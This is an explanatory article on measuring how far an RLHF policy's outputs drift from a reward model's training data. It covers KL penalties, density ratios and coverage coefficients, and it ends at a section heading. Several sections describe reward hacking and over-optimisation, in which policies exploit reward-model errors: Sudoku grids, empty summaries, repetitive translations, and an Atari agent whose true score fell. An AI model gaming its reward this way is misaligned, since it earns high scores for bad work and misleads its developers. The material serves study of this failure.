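# Support audits for reinforcement learning on language models: measuring how far a policy's outputs have moved from the reward model's training data

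## Reward models and the responses they are asked to score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people (or some other judge) would prefer. Developers use it to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model in this role is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

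The reward model learns from a fixed collection of prompts, responses and judgements, called the reward training data. The policy keeps changing, and after enough updates it may write responses unlike any in that collection, which the reward model will still score. A support audit checks whether the policy's current responses still fall within the support of the reward training data, meaning the region that the data cover well enough for the score to be learned there rather than extrapolated. The term "support audit" covers a set of measurements from several research literatures, and there is no agreed protocol for carrying one out.

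### The training pipeline

The classic recipe starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text from the web, and adds three stages. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the standard early example.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns from good answers to sample prompts. Human writers, or now more often other language models, produce the answers, and the base model trains to predict each token from the prompt and the preceding tokens. This is behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour, and it involves no score. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

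Next the developers collect comparisons. They sample two or more responses to the same prompt, typically from the fine-tuned model, and ask a judge which is better. The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

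P(y⁺ over y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the collected pairs:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. More important for an audit, the loss is averaged only over the collected pairs. The fitted weights also produce scores for other responses, but no term in the loss corrects them.

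Reinforcement learning then samples responses to a set of prompts from the current policy (on-policy generations), scores them, and updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The prompts may also be absent from the reward model's training data. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and Lambert notes that its documentation leaves unclear whether any prompts were in both sets.

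Pushed too far, this process can ruin the text: policies start repeating themselves, switching languages or filling their answers with special characters. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that reinforcement learning started from, written π₀ here:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Both averages are over responses y sampled from the current policy π. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows quickly when π gives high probability to responses that π₀ would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, but it does not impose a fixed limit. The policy that maximises the objective weights each response in proportion to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If β = 0.1 and the scores of two responses differ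 by 2 (invented values), the odds between them shift, relative to π₀, by a factor of e^20, nearly 500 million, in favour of the higher-scoring response, so a response that π₀ would almost never produce can become routine.

The penalty also measures distance from π₀, whereas an auditor wants to know the distance from the reward model's training data. If the pairs in that data came from π₀, the penalty is a rough guide to that distance. If they came from other models, or from an older version of the policy, a small KL divergence is weak evidence that the policy's outputs are still close to the training data.

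### One prompt through the stages

An invented example shows which texts enter the reward model's training. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?"

| Stage | Response | In the reward training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A hired writer's answer, 60 words | No. Only the policy trains on it |
| Collecting comparisons | Sample A: 50 words, correct. Sample B: 90 words, correct, with an everyday comparison. The judge prefers B | Yes, both, with the label "B over A" |
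| Reinforcement learning, early | 100 words with one comparison | No, but it closely resembles B |
| Reinforcement learning, late | 700 words with nine comparisons, headings and a closing list | No, and nothing in the data resembles it |

Suppose the longer answer won in most of the collected pairs. A reward model that scores only length will then fit those pairs well and give the 700-word answer the highest score, although no judge compared an answer of that length with a shorter one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate the same failure. They also report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better, in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up.

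### Whole responses, single steps and programmatic checks

The reward model described so far scores a response as a whole. Researchers working on mathematics and other multi-step reasoning also use process reward models, which score each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole-response score as r = R(p, τ), where p is the problem and τ is the complete chain of reasoning, and the score for step i as rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), which also takes into account the steps before it. A process reward model's training data have a label for every step, commonly 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the loss penalises the model at each step for giving a low probability to the right label.

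An audit of a process reward model should compare each step, together with its prefix (the prompt and everything produced so far), with the training data. A solution can resemble that data for ten steps and depart from it at the eleventh. Liu and colleagues stress that the training data must cover varied intermediate states as well as finished solutions, which makes them expensive to build. They also report that process reward models can suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where the policy gets high scores for bad work, and suggest that too few step-level labels may be a cause. Across both types of reward model, they find that many existing models still generalise unreliably when the subject, the difficulty of the problems or the format of the reasoning changes.

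Support audits do not apply to programmatic checkers, which run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with the known solution. A checker is not fitted to examples, so it has no training data for the policy to move away from. It can still reward bad work, such as a program that exploits a gap in the tests, but the fault then lies in the specification. Learned reward models remain in use alongside checkers because checkers need problems with known answers and mostly return a result only at the end. Training for DeepSeek R1, the model that popularised training on checkable rewards, ended with a round of reinforcement learning that used checkers for reasoning problems and preference-trained reward models for general requests. In such a mixture, an auditor would examine only the responses that a learned model scored.

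Some developers instead prompt a general language model to act as the judge. If they also fine-tuned the model on recorded judgements, those records can serve as the reference set. Otherwise, there is no reward training data to audit against, and an auditor would have to check the model's judgements directly.

### Origins of the concern, 2018 to 2023

The concern predates the use of reward models on language models, which began in 2019. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme for agents trained on learned rewards. They noted that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, but that a reward model should also be accurate on states the agent has never visited. Otherwise the agent has no reliable incentive to try good courses of action that are new to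 it, or to avoid bad ones. They knew of no principled solution, but as stopgaps they proposed widening the training data, or detecting unfamiliar inputs and referring them to a person. A support audit applies the detection idea to a whole training run.

Leike and colleagues illustrated the problem with an experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Atari games have a built-in score, which the experimenters could treat as the true reward, both to simulate human preferences and to check the results. They froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. As training went on, the agent's return according to the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues recommended online feedback instead, in which people keep judging the agent's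 current behaviour so that they can correct a loophole once the agent starts to exploit it.

The Atari run is good evidence that an agent can exploit a fixed reward model. It is weaker evidence about support, because the two curves do not show where the reward model's errors occurred. The plot would look the same whether the new agent reached screens unlike any in the reward training data or exploited errors on ordinary screens.

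In this pattern, now called over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward, a trusted measure of quality, stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning a high score from the reward model, even on new prompts, but the higher score no longer reflects progress towards the goal.

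Observing this in a language model requires trusted judgements at many points in a run, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model along the way. Gold scores first rose and later declined.

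The experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, in which case results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to human judges. The gold model is also a trained network, so its scores for responses far from its own training data are extrapolations too.

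A proxy can also mislead on responses within the support. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting the highest proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the gold reward falls short of the proxy score even if every response resembles the reward model's training data. When reward and noise are both normally distributed, each point gained on the proxy brings on average Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. Under these assumptions, the gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy score but never declines. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the observed decline, which Gao and colleagues expect is mainly due to samples shifting out of the reward model's training distribution, where the relation between the two scores weakens.

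This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the curves. They measured distance as the KL divergence from the initial policy, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, and small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially while raising it only slightly.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a dilemma in training reward models. A reward model trained only on old responses is likely to generalise badly, but retraining it on fresh samples from the policy lets it influence its own future training data. Features that the reward model overrates become more common among the responses people judge, while those it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, feedback can hardly correct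 the error.

Casper and colleagues observed that developers of language models usually train the reward model first and the policy afterwards. The reward model is then inaccurate outside its training distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Developers usually respond by collecting new preference labels after a certain number of training steps. Refreshing too early wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Casper and colleagues classed these problems as tractable, unlike others they considered fundamental to the method.

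They also noted that the timing is hard to get right, because over-optimisation is difficult to detect during training without labelled examples from the regions that the policy is currently exploring. They mentioned two possible substitutes for these labels, the shift in KL divergence and the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Both are much cheaper than new labels. The measurements in a support audit are appealing for the same reason, provided that they rise when the reward model's errors do.

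## What counts as inside the support of the training data

In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Let μ be the source of the responses in the reward model's training data, usually an earlier version of the policy. By this definition, a response y to a prompt x is inside the support whenever μ(y | x) > 0.

For language models this condition excludes nothing. The last layer of the network is a softmax, which turns a raw score zᵢ for each possible token into a probability:

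P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

A softmax gives every token a positive probability at every position, because e^z is positive for every finite z. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. If μ gives each of 700 random tokens a probability of one in a million, the resulting gibberish has probability 10^−4200 and still counts as inside the support. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) relies on this property, because its correction method only works if the source model could in principle have written everything the current policy writes. The property doesn't help an auditor, because every policy counts as inside the support at every stage of training. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) allows for one exception, which is that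 some samplers cut off unlikely tokens and so give them a probability of exactly zero. But the support would then depend on a sampler setting.

Defining the support by the recorded responses, instead of by the model that wrote them, has the opposite problem of excluding too much. Only exact copies would count as inside, so almost any new answer longer than a few words would be outside. The workable definitions lie between these extremes, and all of them require someone to choose a cut-off.

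### Probability thresholds

The simplest repair is to replace zero with a small positive number ε and require μ(y | x) > ε. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) defines support this way for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. The threshold works poorly for text because a response is a sequence of hundreds of actions, whereas an action in offline reinforcement learning may be one movement of a simulated robot. If the source gives each token a probability of 0.5, a 200-token response has a probability of about 6 × 10^−61. A gibberish string of ten one-in-a-million tokens has a probability of 10^−60, so any ε low enough to include the 200-token response also includes the gibberish.

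A threshold on each token's probability avoids the length problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) uses a threshold of 0.0001. However, a per-token threshold doesn't account for how low probabilities compound across tokens. A run of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would pass, although the source would practically never produce it.

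The threshold can also apply to a whole class of responses. Wu and colleagues add up the probability of all correct answers to a question and call the question accessible to a model if the total exceeds ε. They study which problems a model can solve, so their "support" does not refer to reward training data, but an auditor can similarly pick a pattern, such as answers with headings and a closing list, and estimate how often the source produced it. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the pattern is inside the support if it appears in more than one in 1,000 of the source's responses. The result depends on which patterns the auditor picks.

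### Density ratios

A threshold ignores how often the policy produces a response, and an error on a response that the policy never writes does no harm. The density ratio takes both sides into account:

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

A ratio of 10 means that the current policy π writes the response ten times as often as the source did. The ratio matters because it links the reward model's error on its training distribution to its error on the policy's outputs. Write e(x, y) for the size of the error, after removing any constant offset in the scores. If w never exceeds some bound C, then

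E_π[e] = E_μ[w · e] ≤ C · E_μ[e]

so the average error on the policy's outputs is at most C times the average error on responses like those in the training data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses such bounds to compare training methods. Its strongest condition, global coverage, requires w ≤ C for all policies. The paper proves that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, is guaranteed to reach the best policy only under global coverage. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. The analysis assumes that the starting model also generated the preference pairs, which is often untrue in practice.

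The ratio between the policy's probability and the source's multiplies across the tokens of a response. If the policy gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the source does, the ratio over 100 tokens is 1.05^100, or about 131. Reward models train on pairs, and Ackermann and colleagues show that the weight of a pair is the product of the ratios of its two responses, which is about 17,000 if both have this ratio. In their error bound for a reward model trained with such weights, one term is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of pairs. Keeping that term as small as it would be with W = 1 takes W² times as many pairs, or about 300 million times as many in this example. A reader would hardly notice the change to each token, yet the bound is now too loose to be useful. The reward model may still be accurate, because the bound describes the worst case.

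Calculating w also requires μ's probability for the response. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, which assumes that a known model wrote all the training responses. Many preference datasets mix responses from several models and from people. Prompt probabilities cancel out of the ratio only if reward model training and reinforcement learning draw prompts from the same distribution. Otherwise, a policy can have a ratio of 1 on every response even when the prompts are of a kind absent from the reward model's training data.

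### Average coverage

The largest ratio may belong to a single freak response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, work instead with an average over the policy's own outputs, called a coverage coefficient:

C^π = E_π[w] = E_μ[w²]

It equals 1 when the policy and the source are identical. In general it is one more than the chi-squared divergence, E_μ[(w − 1)²]. The coefficient also gives a bound on the error, through the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

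E_π[e] ≤ √(C^π · E_μ[e²])

This holds even when training has pushed the policy towards the reward model's mistakes, provided that E_μ[e²] is the true average on the source distribution. That average has to be estimated on held-out data.

The KL divergence averages log w, whereas the coverage coefficient averages w, so a very large ratio raises the KL divergence much less. Two hypothetical policies show how far the measures can disagree. The source included a worked example in 10% of its answers. Policy A includes one in every answer and otherwise matches the source. Policy B imitates the source 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it writes one particular response that the source would write once in two million attempts.

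| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the source | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 20,000 |
| Coverage coefficient | 10 | 201 |
| Expected examples of the new habit in 100,000 training responses | 10,000 | 0.05 |

Policy A has moved about 25 times as far as policy B in KL divergence, but the reward model's training data includes thousands of answers like policy A's and most likely none like policy B's odd response. The coverage coefficient correctly ranks policy B as farther from that data. If the root-mean-square error on the source distribution is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.32 for policy A and 1.42 for policy B. Song and colleagues show more generally that with the KL divergence held at k, the largest ratio can still reach e^(k/π(y | x)). For k = 0.1 and a response that makes up 1% of the policy's output, this is e^10, or about 22,000.

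Huang and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and they replace it with a chi-squared penalty. In their theory, an algorithm that simply maximises a fitted reward needs data covering every policy it might choose, because it may choose a badly covered policy whose score is inflated. If the algorithm instead lowers the scores of uncertain responses, the data only has to cover the good policy it is meant to match. Ordinary reward-model training followed by reinforcement learning is closer to the first kind, so good coverage at the start of a run is not enough, and the auditor has to measure the policy that training has reached.

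The average has weaknesses too. A coefficient of 10 may mean a ratio of 10 everywhere, or no change on 99% of prompts and a coefficient of 901 on the rest. The average is also hard to estimate, because rare responses with huge ratios dominate it. An auditor who draws 100 responses from policy B has a 37% chance of missing the odd response, and would then estimate 0.99 when the true value is 201.

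### Effective sample size

Another way to express coverage is to estimate how much of the reward training data still bears on the current policy. Give each of n training examples the weight wᵢ, its density ratio (for pairs, the product of the two ratios). The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

n_eff equals n when the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight is much larger than the others. If 999 of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 1 and the last pair has the weight of about 17,000 calculated above, n_eff is 1.1, so an average over the weighted dataset is little more reliable than a judgement on a single pair.

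For a large sample of single responses, n_eff / n is close to 1/C^π. The weights average 1 over responses from the source, so they cannot all be 131. Suppose instead that the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution and that the median ratio among the policy's own responses is 131. The coverage coefficient is then 131², again about 17,000, and 100,000 training responses give an effective sample size of about six. For pairs, n_eff / n is roughly the square of the fraction for single responses, and no realistic dataset is large enough. Ackermann and colleagues, who retrain the reward model with such weights, therefore first raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01.

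A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one can be misleading because the formula only covers responses that are in the data. For example, policy B's odd response has a 95% chance of being absent from a set of 100,000 training responses. If it is absent, all the weights in that set are 0.99, and the formula returns the full 100,000.

### Staying in the support and staying close to the distribution

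Policy A has moved a long way without leaving the data, which is the kind of case Kumar and colleagues had in mind. They studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action and updates those estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value. When the dataset is fixed, that action is often one that the data do not contain and whose value the network has overestimated. In one test with expert data for a simulated running robot, the agent's estimated values were large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and adding data did not close the gap.

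Earlier methods kept the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. Kumar and colleagues argued that this is stricter than necessary, because if the recorded behaviour was nearly random, a policy that stays close to it will also act nearly at random, even when the data contains enough to learn a good policy. Their algorithm, BEAR, aims only to keep the policy away from actions whose probability under the recorded behaviour is below a threshold ε, and lets it choose freely among the rest. Raising ε reduces the error from unfamiliar actions but may rule out the best ones.

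A support audit should distinguish a change in the distribution of responses from a departure from the support. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the distribution. If it works well, the policy will concentrate on the kinds of answer that the judges preferred and drop the others, so most measures of distance will rise. An auditor who treats every rise as a departure from the support will raise false alarms on successful runs.

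But support is difficult to measure separately from distance. Kumar and colleagues did not know the recorded policy's probabilities, so they constrained the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds on BEAR, argues that the case for treating this distance as a support constraint is largely empirical. It also reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets. The objection is fair, and it also applies to audits of text. Any distance between text samples needs separate evidence that it distinguishes new behaviour from a new mixture of old behaviour.

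### Two responses per prompt

All the definitions so far require knowing μ(y | x). An auditor who has only the data has very little evidence about this distribution for any one prompt, because preference datasets often contain just two responses for each.

A short calculation shows how thin. If the source produces some pattern at rate p, the chance that n independent responses all lack it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with never having seen the pattern:

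p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

For n = 2 the exact limit is 78%, so two plain-prose answers to a prompt are compatible with a source that answers it with a bulleted list three times out of four. The limit is 0.3% for n = 1,000 and 0.003% for n = 100,000. The 95% confidence level applies only if the pattern was chosen without looking at the training data, for example because the auditor noticed it in the policy's outputs. The examples must also be independent. Two answers to the same prompt are not independent, nor are fifty prompts from the same user, so the number of separate prompts or users is a safer value for n.

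Wu and colleagues ran into the same limit when measuring which questions a model can solve. They count a question as inside a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes a check, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n when each answer succeeds with probability s. On one set of counting puzzles, a model called ProRL, trained at length on checkable problems, solved 28% of the questions in a single attempt, against 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%, so which model had the wider support depended on the number of samples. Totals can also hide changes in which questions are covered. In another of their comparisons, the models before and after training each solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same. An audit that reports only the share of prompts inside the support could miss this kind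 of change.

### Why every audit depends on a representation

To get from n = 2 to a useful sample size, an auditor has to pool responses to different prompts, and that requires some description under which they are comparable. The description is called a representation, written φ(x, y). It may be a single number such as length, a list of the steps in a trace, or a vector of several thousand numbers taken from inside a neural network. Support can then mean closeness to at least one training example:

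minᵢ ‖φ(x, y) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖ ≤ δ

This approach needs no probabilities from the source model, so it works for data of mixed or unknown origin. Its results depend on φ and on the distance δ that the auditor accepts as close. Requiring several near neighbours instead of one guards against a stray example making a whole region count as inside the support.

A coarse representation of the text can show that a policy has left the training data, but not that it has stayed within it. Suppose a pattern appears in none of 100,000 independent training responses but in 30% of the policy's responses. By the 3/n rule, the pattern's rate in the training distribution is below 0.003%, so its density ratio is at least 10,000. This ratio is a weighted average of the ratios of the responses that show the pattern, so at least one of those responses must have a ratio of 10,000 or more, and a finer representation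 would not change that.

A reassuring result is less conclusive, because the representation may miss a change in the policy's outputs. For example, a policy could start citing an invented study in every answer while keeping exactly the same spread of lengths as the training data. Every ratio based on length would then be 1. A representation that records citations would show the change, and one that separates real from invented citations would show it more clearly. But finer representations spread the same data over more categories. If an auditor divides 100,000 responses evenly among 10,000 patterns, each pattern has only ten examples, and many small differences between the policy and the data will be due to chance.

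Ideally the representation would match the features that the reward model uses. Theory offers some support for this. Huang and colleagues note that, for models that are linear in known features, earlier researchers used coverage of the features to derive better guarantees than density ratios give. A linear model with ten features needs data that vary in ten directions, rather than an example of every response. However, a real reward model learns its features during training, and they may include irrelevant ones, such as length in the earlier example of the blue sky.

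### Pretraining and prompted judges

A reward model starts from a language model trained on far more text than the preference data contain, so it may score some unfamiliar responses correctly. Suppose all the preference pairs are in English and the policy begins to answer in French. Every ratio-based measure would show a large departure, but the reward model may already represent a clear French explanation much as it represents a clear English one. Song and colleagues similarly argue that when the data contain only mediocre responses, DPO can raise the probability of a better response absent from the data if the model generalizes across responses. Without such generalization, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of bad responses.

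It is better to define support by the preference data alone and to measure accuracy outside it, because pretraining text comes without judgements. A model can learn from pretraining text what French prose looks like, and perhaps what French readers praise, but not how the people who labelled the preference data would have ranked two French answers. Accuracy outside the support could be high or low, but Liu and colleagues found that reward models generalise unreliably across subjects and formats, which suggests that what a model learns in pretraining often does not carry over.

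When developers only prompt a language model to act as the judge, there is no reward training data. The few examples they may include in the instructions are a poor substitute, since a pattern absent from five examples could still occur at a rate of up to 45%.

A more useful reference set consists of responses on which people have checked the judge's verdicts. If the judge was right on all of 300 independent cases, the 3/n rule puts its error rate below about 1%, but only for responses drawn from the same source as those 300. The auditor can then measure how closely the policy's outputs still resemble the checked cases, which indicates how far the accuracy figure still applies but not what the judge learned.

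Some of a judge model's faults are unrelated to whether a response is unfamiliar. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano to compare summaries and found that it slightly favoured whichever response came first. For evaluation, they presented each pair in both orders and treated inconsistent verdicts as ties. They also used the judge's verdicts to train a reward model. The labelled pairs are then the usual reference set for auditing the reward model, but the reward model may have learned the judge's faults even on responses well inside that set.

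## Why matching the domain is not enough

A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, but a domain label such as "maths" or "summarisation" describes only the prompt. Developers often check a reward model's training data by domain, for example by looking for preference pairs about maths problems when the policy will be trained on maths problems. This check can miss differences in the responses, because two datasets can share every prompt and still contain completely different kinds of response.

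### Prompts and responses in the KL divergence

Let p(x) be the distribution of prompts in reinforcement learning and q(x) the distribution of prompts in the reward training data. Reinforcement learning then produces the pair (x, y) with probability p(x)π(y | x), while the reward training data contain it with probability q(x)μ(y | x). The logarithm of the ratio between them is a sum:

log [p(x)π(y | x) / (q(x)μ(y | x))] = log [p(x) / q(x)] + log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)]

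Averaging both sides over the pairs that reinforcement learning produces gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

KL(pπ ‖ qμ) = KL(p ‖ q) + E_p[KL(π(· | x) ‖ μ(· | x))]

The prompt term, KL(p ‖ q), is zero when both stages draw prompts from the same distribution. The response term compares the answers to each prompt and averages over prompts. Matching the domain can at best remove the prompt term, and it may not do even that, since two sets of maths problems may differ in difficulty or wording. Reinforcement learning usually draws on a fixed set of prompts, so the prompt term stays constant during a run and any change in the total comes from the response term.

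As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of the prompts in the reward training data and 40% of those in reinforcement learning are about maths, and the prompts don't differ in any other way. The prompt term is then 0.10. If the policy's answers average 300 tokens and the log ratio averages 0.02 per token, the response term is 6. Correcting the share of maths prompts would remove less than 2% of the divergence.

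An auditor can measure the shift in responses separately by having the policy answer prompts from the reward model's training data and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. The prompts used in reinforcement learning need their own check against the prompts in that data. The chain rule separates the shift in prompts from the shift in responses, but it doesn't measure how much harm either causes.

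Collecting more pairs from the same source may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues consider a reward model that can't reproduce human judgement exactly, whatever its weights. Even with unlimited data, training finds the weights that best fit the source's responses, and other weights would generally fit the current policy's responses better. They illustrate this with a toy problem that has only one prompt, so the prompt term is exactly zero. As the policy changed, the reward model quickly became less accurate on the policy's outputs, and the true reward rose and then fell.

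They also tested language models that summarise posts. They reweighted the old pairs and retrained the reward model on them, with no new prompts or labels. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to the reference rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Some of this gain came from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

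### Failures on a familiar task

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, ran three experiments in which the task stayed the same but the policy moved to responses that the reward training data hardly covered. (They obtained similar failures from errors inside the support, caused by mislabelled or biased examples.)

Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a text task. The prompt was the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, read row by row, and the policy had to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid. They trained the classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all of which ended in 1, and it was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids from the same collection. It accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits.

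During reinforcement learning the average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of the completed grids were valid, but fewer than 10% were. The test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test grids also all ended in 1. However, the set-up favoured exploitation, because Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest validation reward. They note that a somewhat stronger penalty would probably have improved the true result.

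Their summarisation experiment used AgreeSum, a task in which the policy writes a summary that is faithful to each of several articles. The reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% validation accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had 7 tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had 2 tokens or fewer. This is a less clear case of reward-model error, because an almost empty summary contradicts nothing and may count as faithful. The reward specification is also partly at fault, because it covers only faithfulness and not informativeness.

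In the translation experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English model using BLEURT, a metric trained on expert ratings of translations, as the reward. Only 0.01% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were longer than 180 tokens, and only 58 of 247,157 were highly repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. The model's average test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens became increasingly repetitive. BLEURT did not penalise this repetition. Early in training, highly repetitive translations of these long sentences averaged 42.7, while those with little repetition averaged 42.3. Even a strong KL penalty did not remove the problem.

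These experiments used small, specialised models that predate current systems, and Pang and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. A larger pretrained reward model might well recognise that a repetitive translation is bad. But the experiments show that a reward model can pass a test on its own task and still misjudge some responses to that task.

### Shifted prompts compared with shifted responses

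To find out whether a shift in the prompts or in the responses reduces a reward model's accuracy more, an experimenter has to change the two separately. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an existing reward model built on DeBERTa, a medium-sized language model, and a dataset of English texts with pairs of summaries ranked by people. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked whether the reward model still preferred the summary people had chosen.

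They also measured calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a reward model gives its preferred response an 80% chance of being the better one, it should be right in 80% of such cases. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of predictions, grouped by confidence, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
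|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompt, possibly because the reward model scored the summaries largely on their own qualities and made little use of the source text. Translation may also have blurred differences between the two summaries, in which case some of the drop reflects labels that no longer fit the translated text.

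In a further test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses at varying rates. With moderate damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With severe damage, confidence fell far enough that calibration was better than on the original text. (A model that is right half the time and 50% confident is perfectly calibrated but useless.) If this pattern holds in reinforcement learning, the reward model's confidence is least trustworthy when the policy has moved a moderate distance. Whether it does is uncertain, because randomly damaged text is unlike anything a policy would learn to write. LeVine and colleagues also say that the damage may not represent any real-world shift, and that the human labels may not apply to badly damaged text.

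They also built a detector for unfamiliar examples from the two reward scores alone:

S = −log(e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂)))

The method comes from image classifiers, where low outputs for every class suggest that an input is unlike the training data. Here S is high when both responses have low scores. The detector's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random shifted example as less familiar than a random ordinary one, and guessing would give 50%. It was 73% for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate for translated responses was 71%, which is too high for decisions about single examples.

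The detector has a more basic weakness for auditing reinforcement learning, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses and high scores lower S. A policy's outputs would therefore look more familiar as it got better at exploiting the reward model. S also depends on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows to vary from prompt to prompt.

### The same data with a reward model of another lineage

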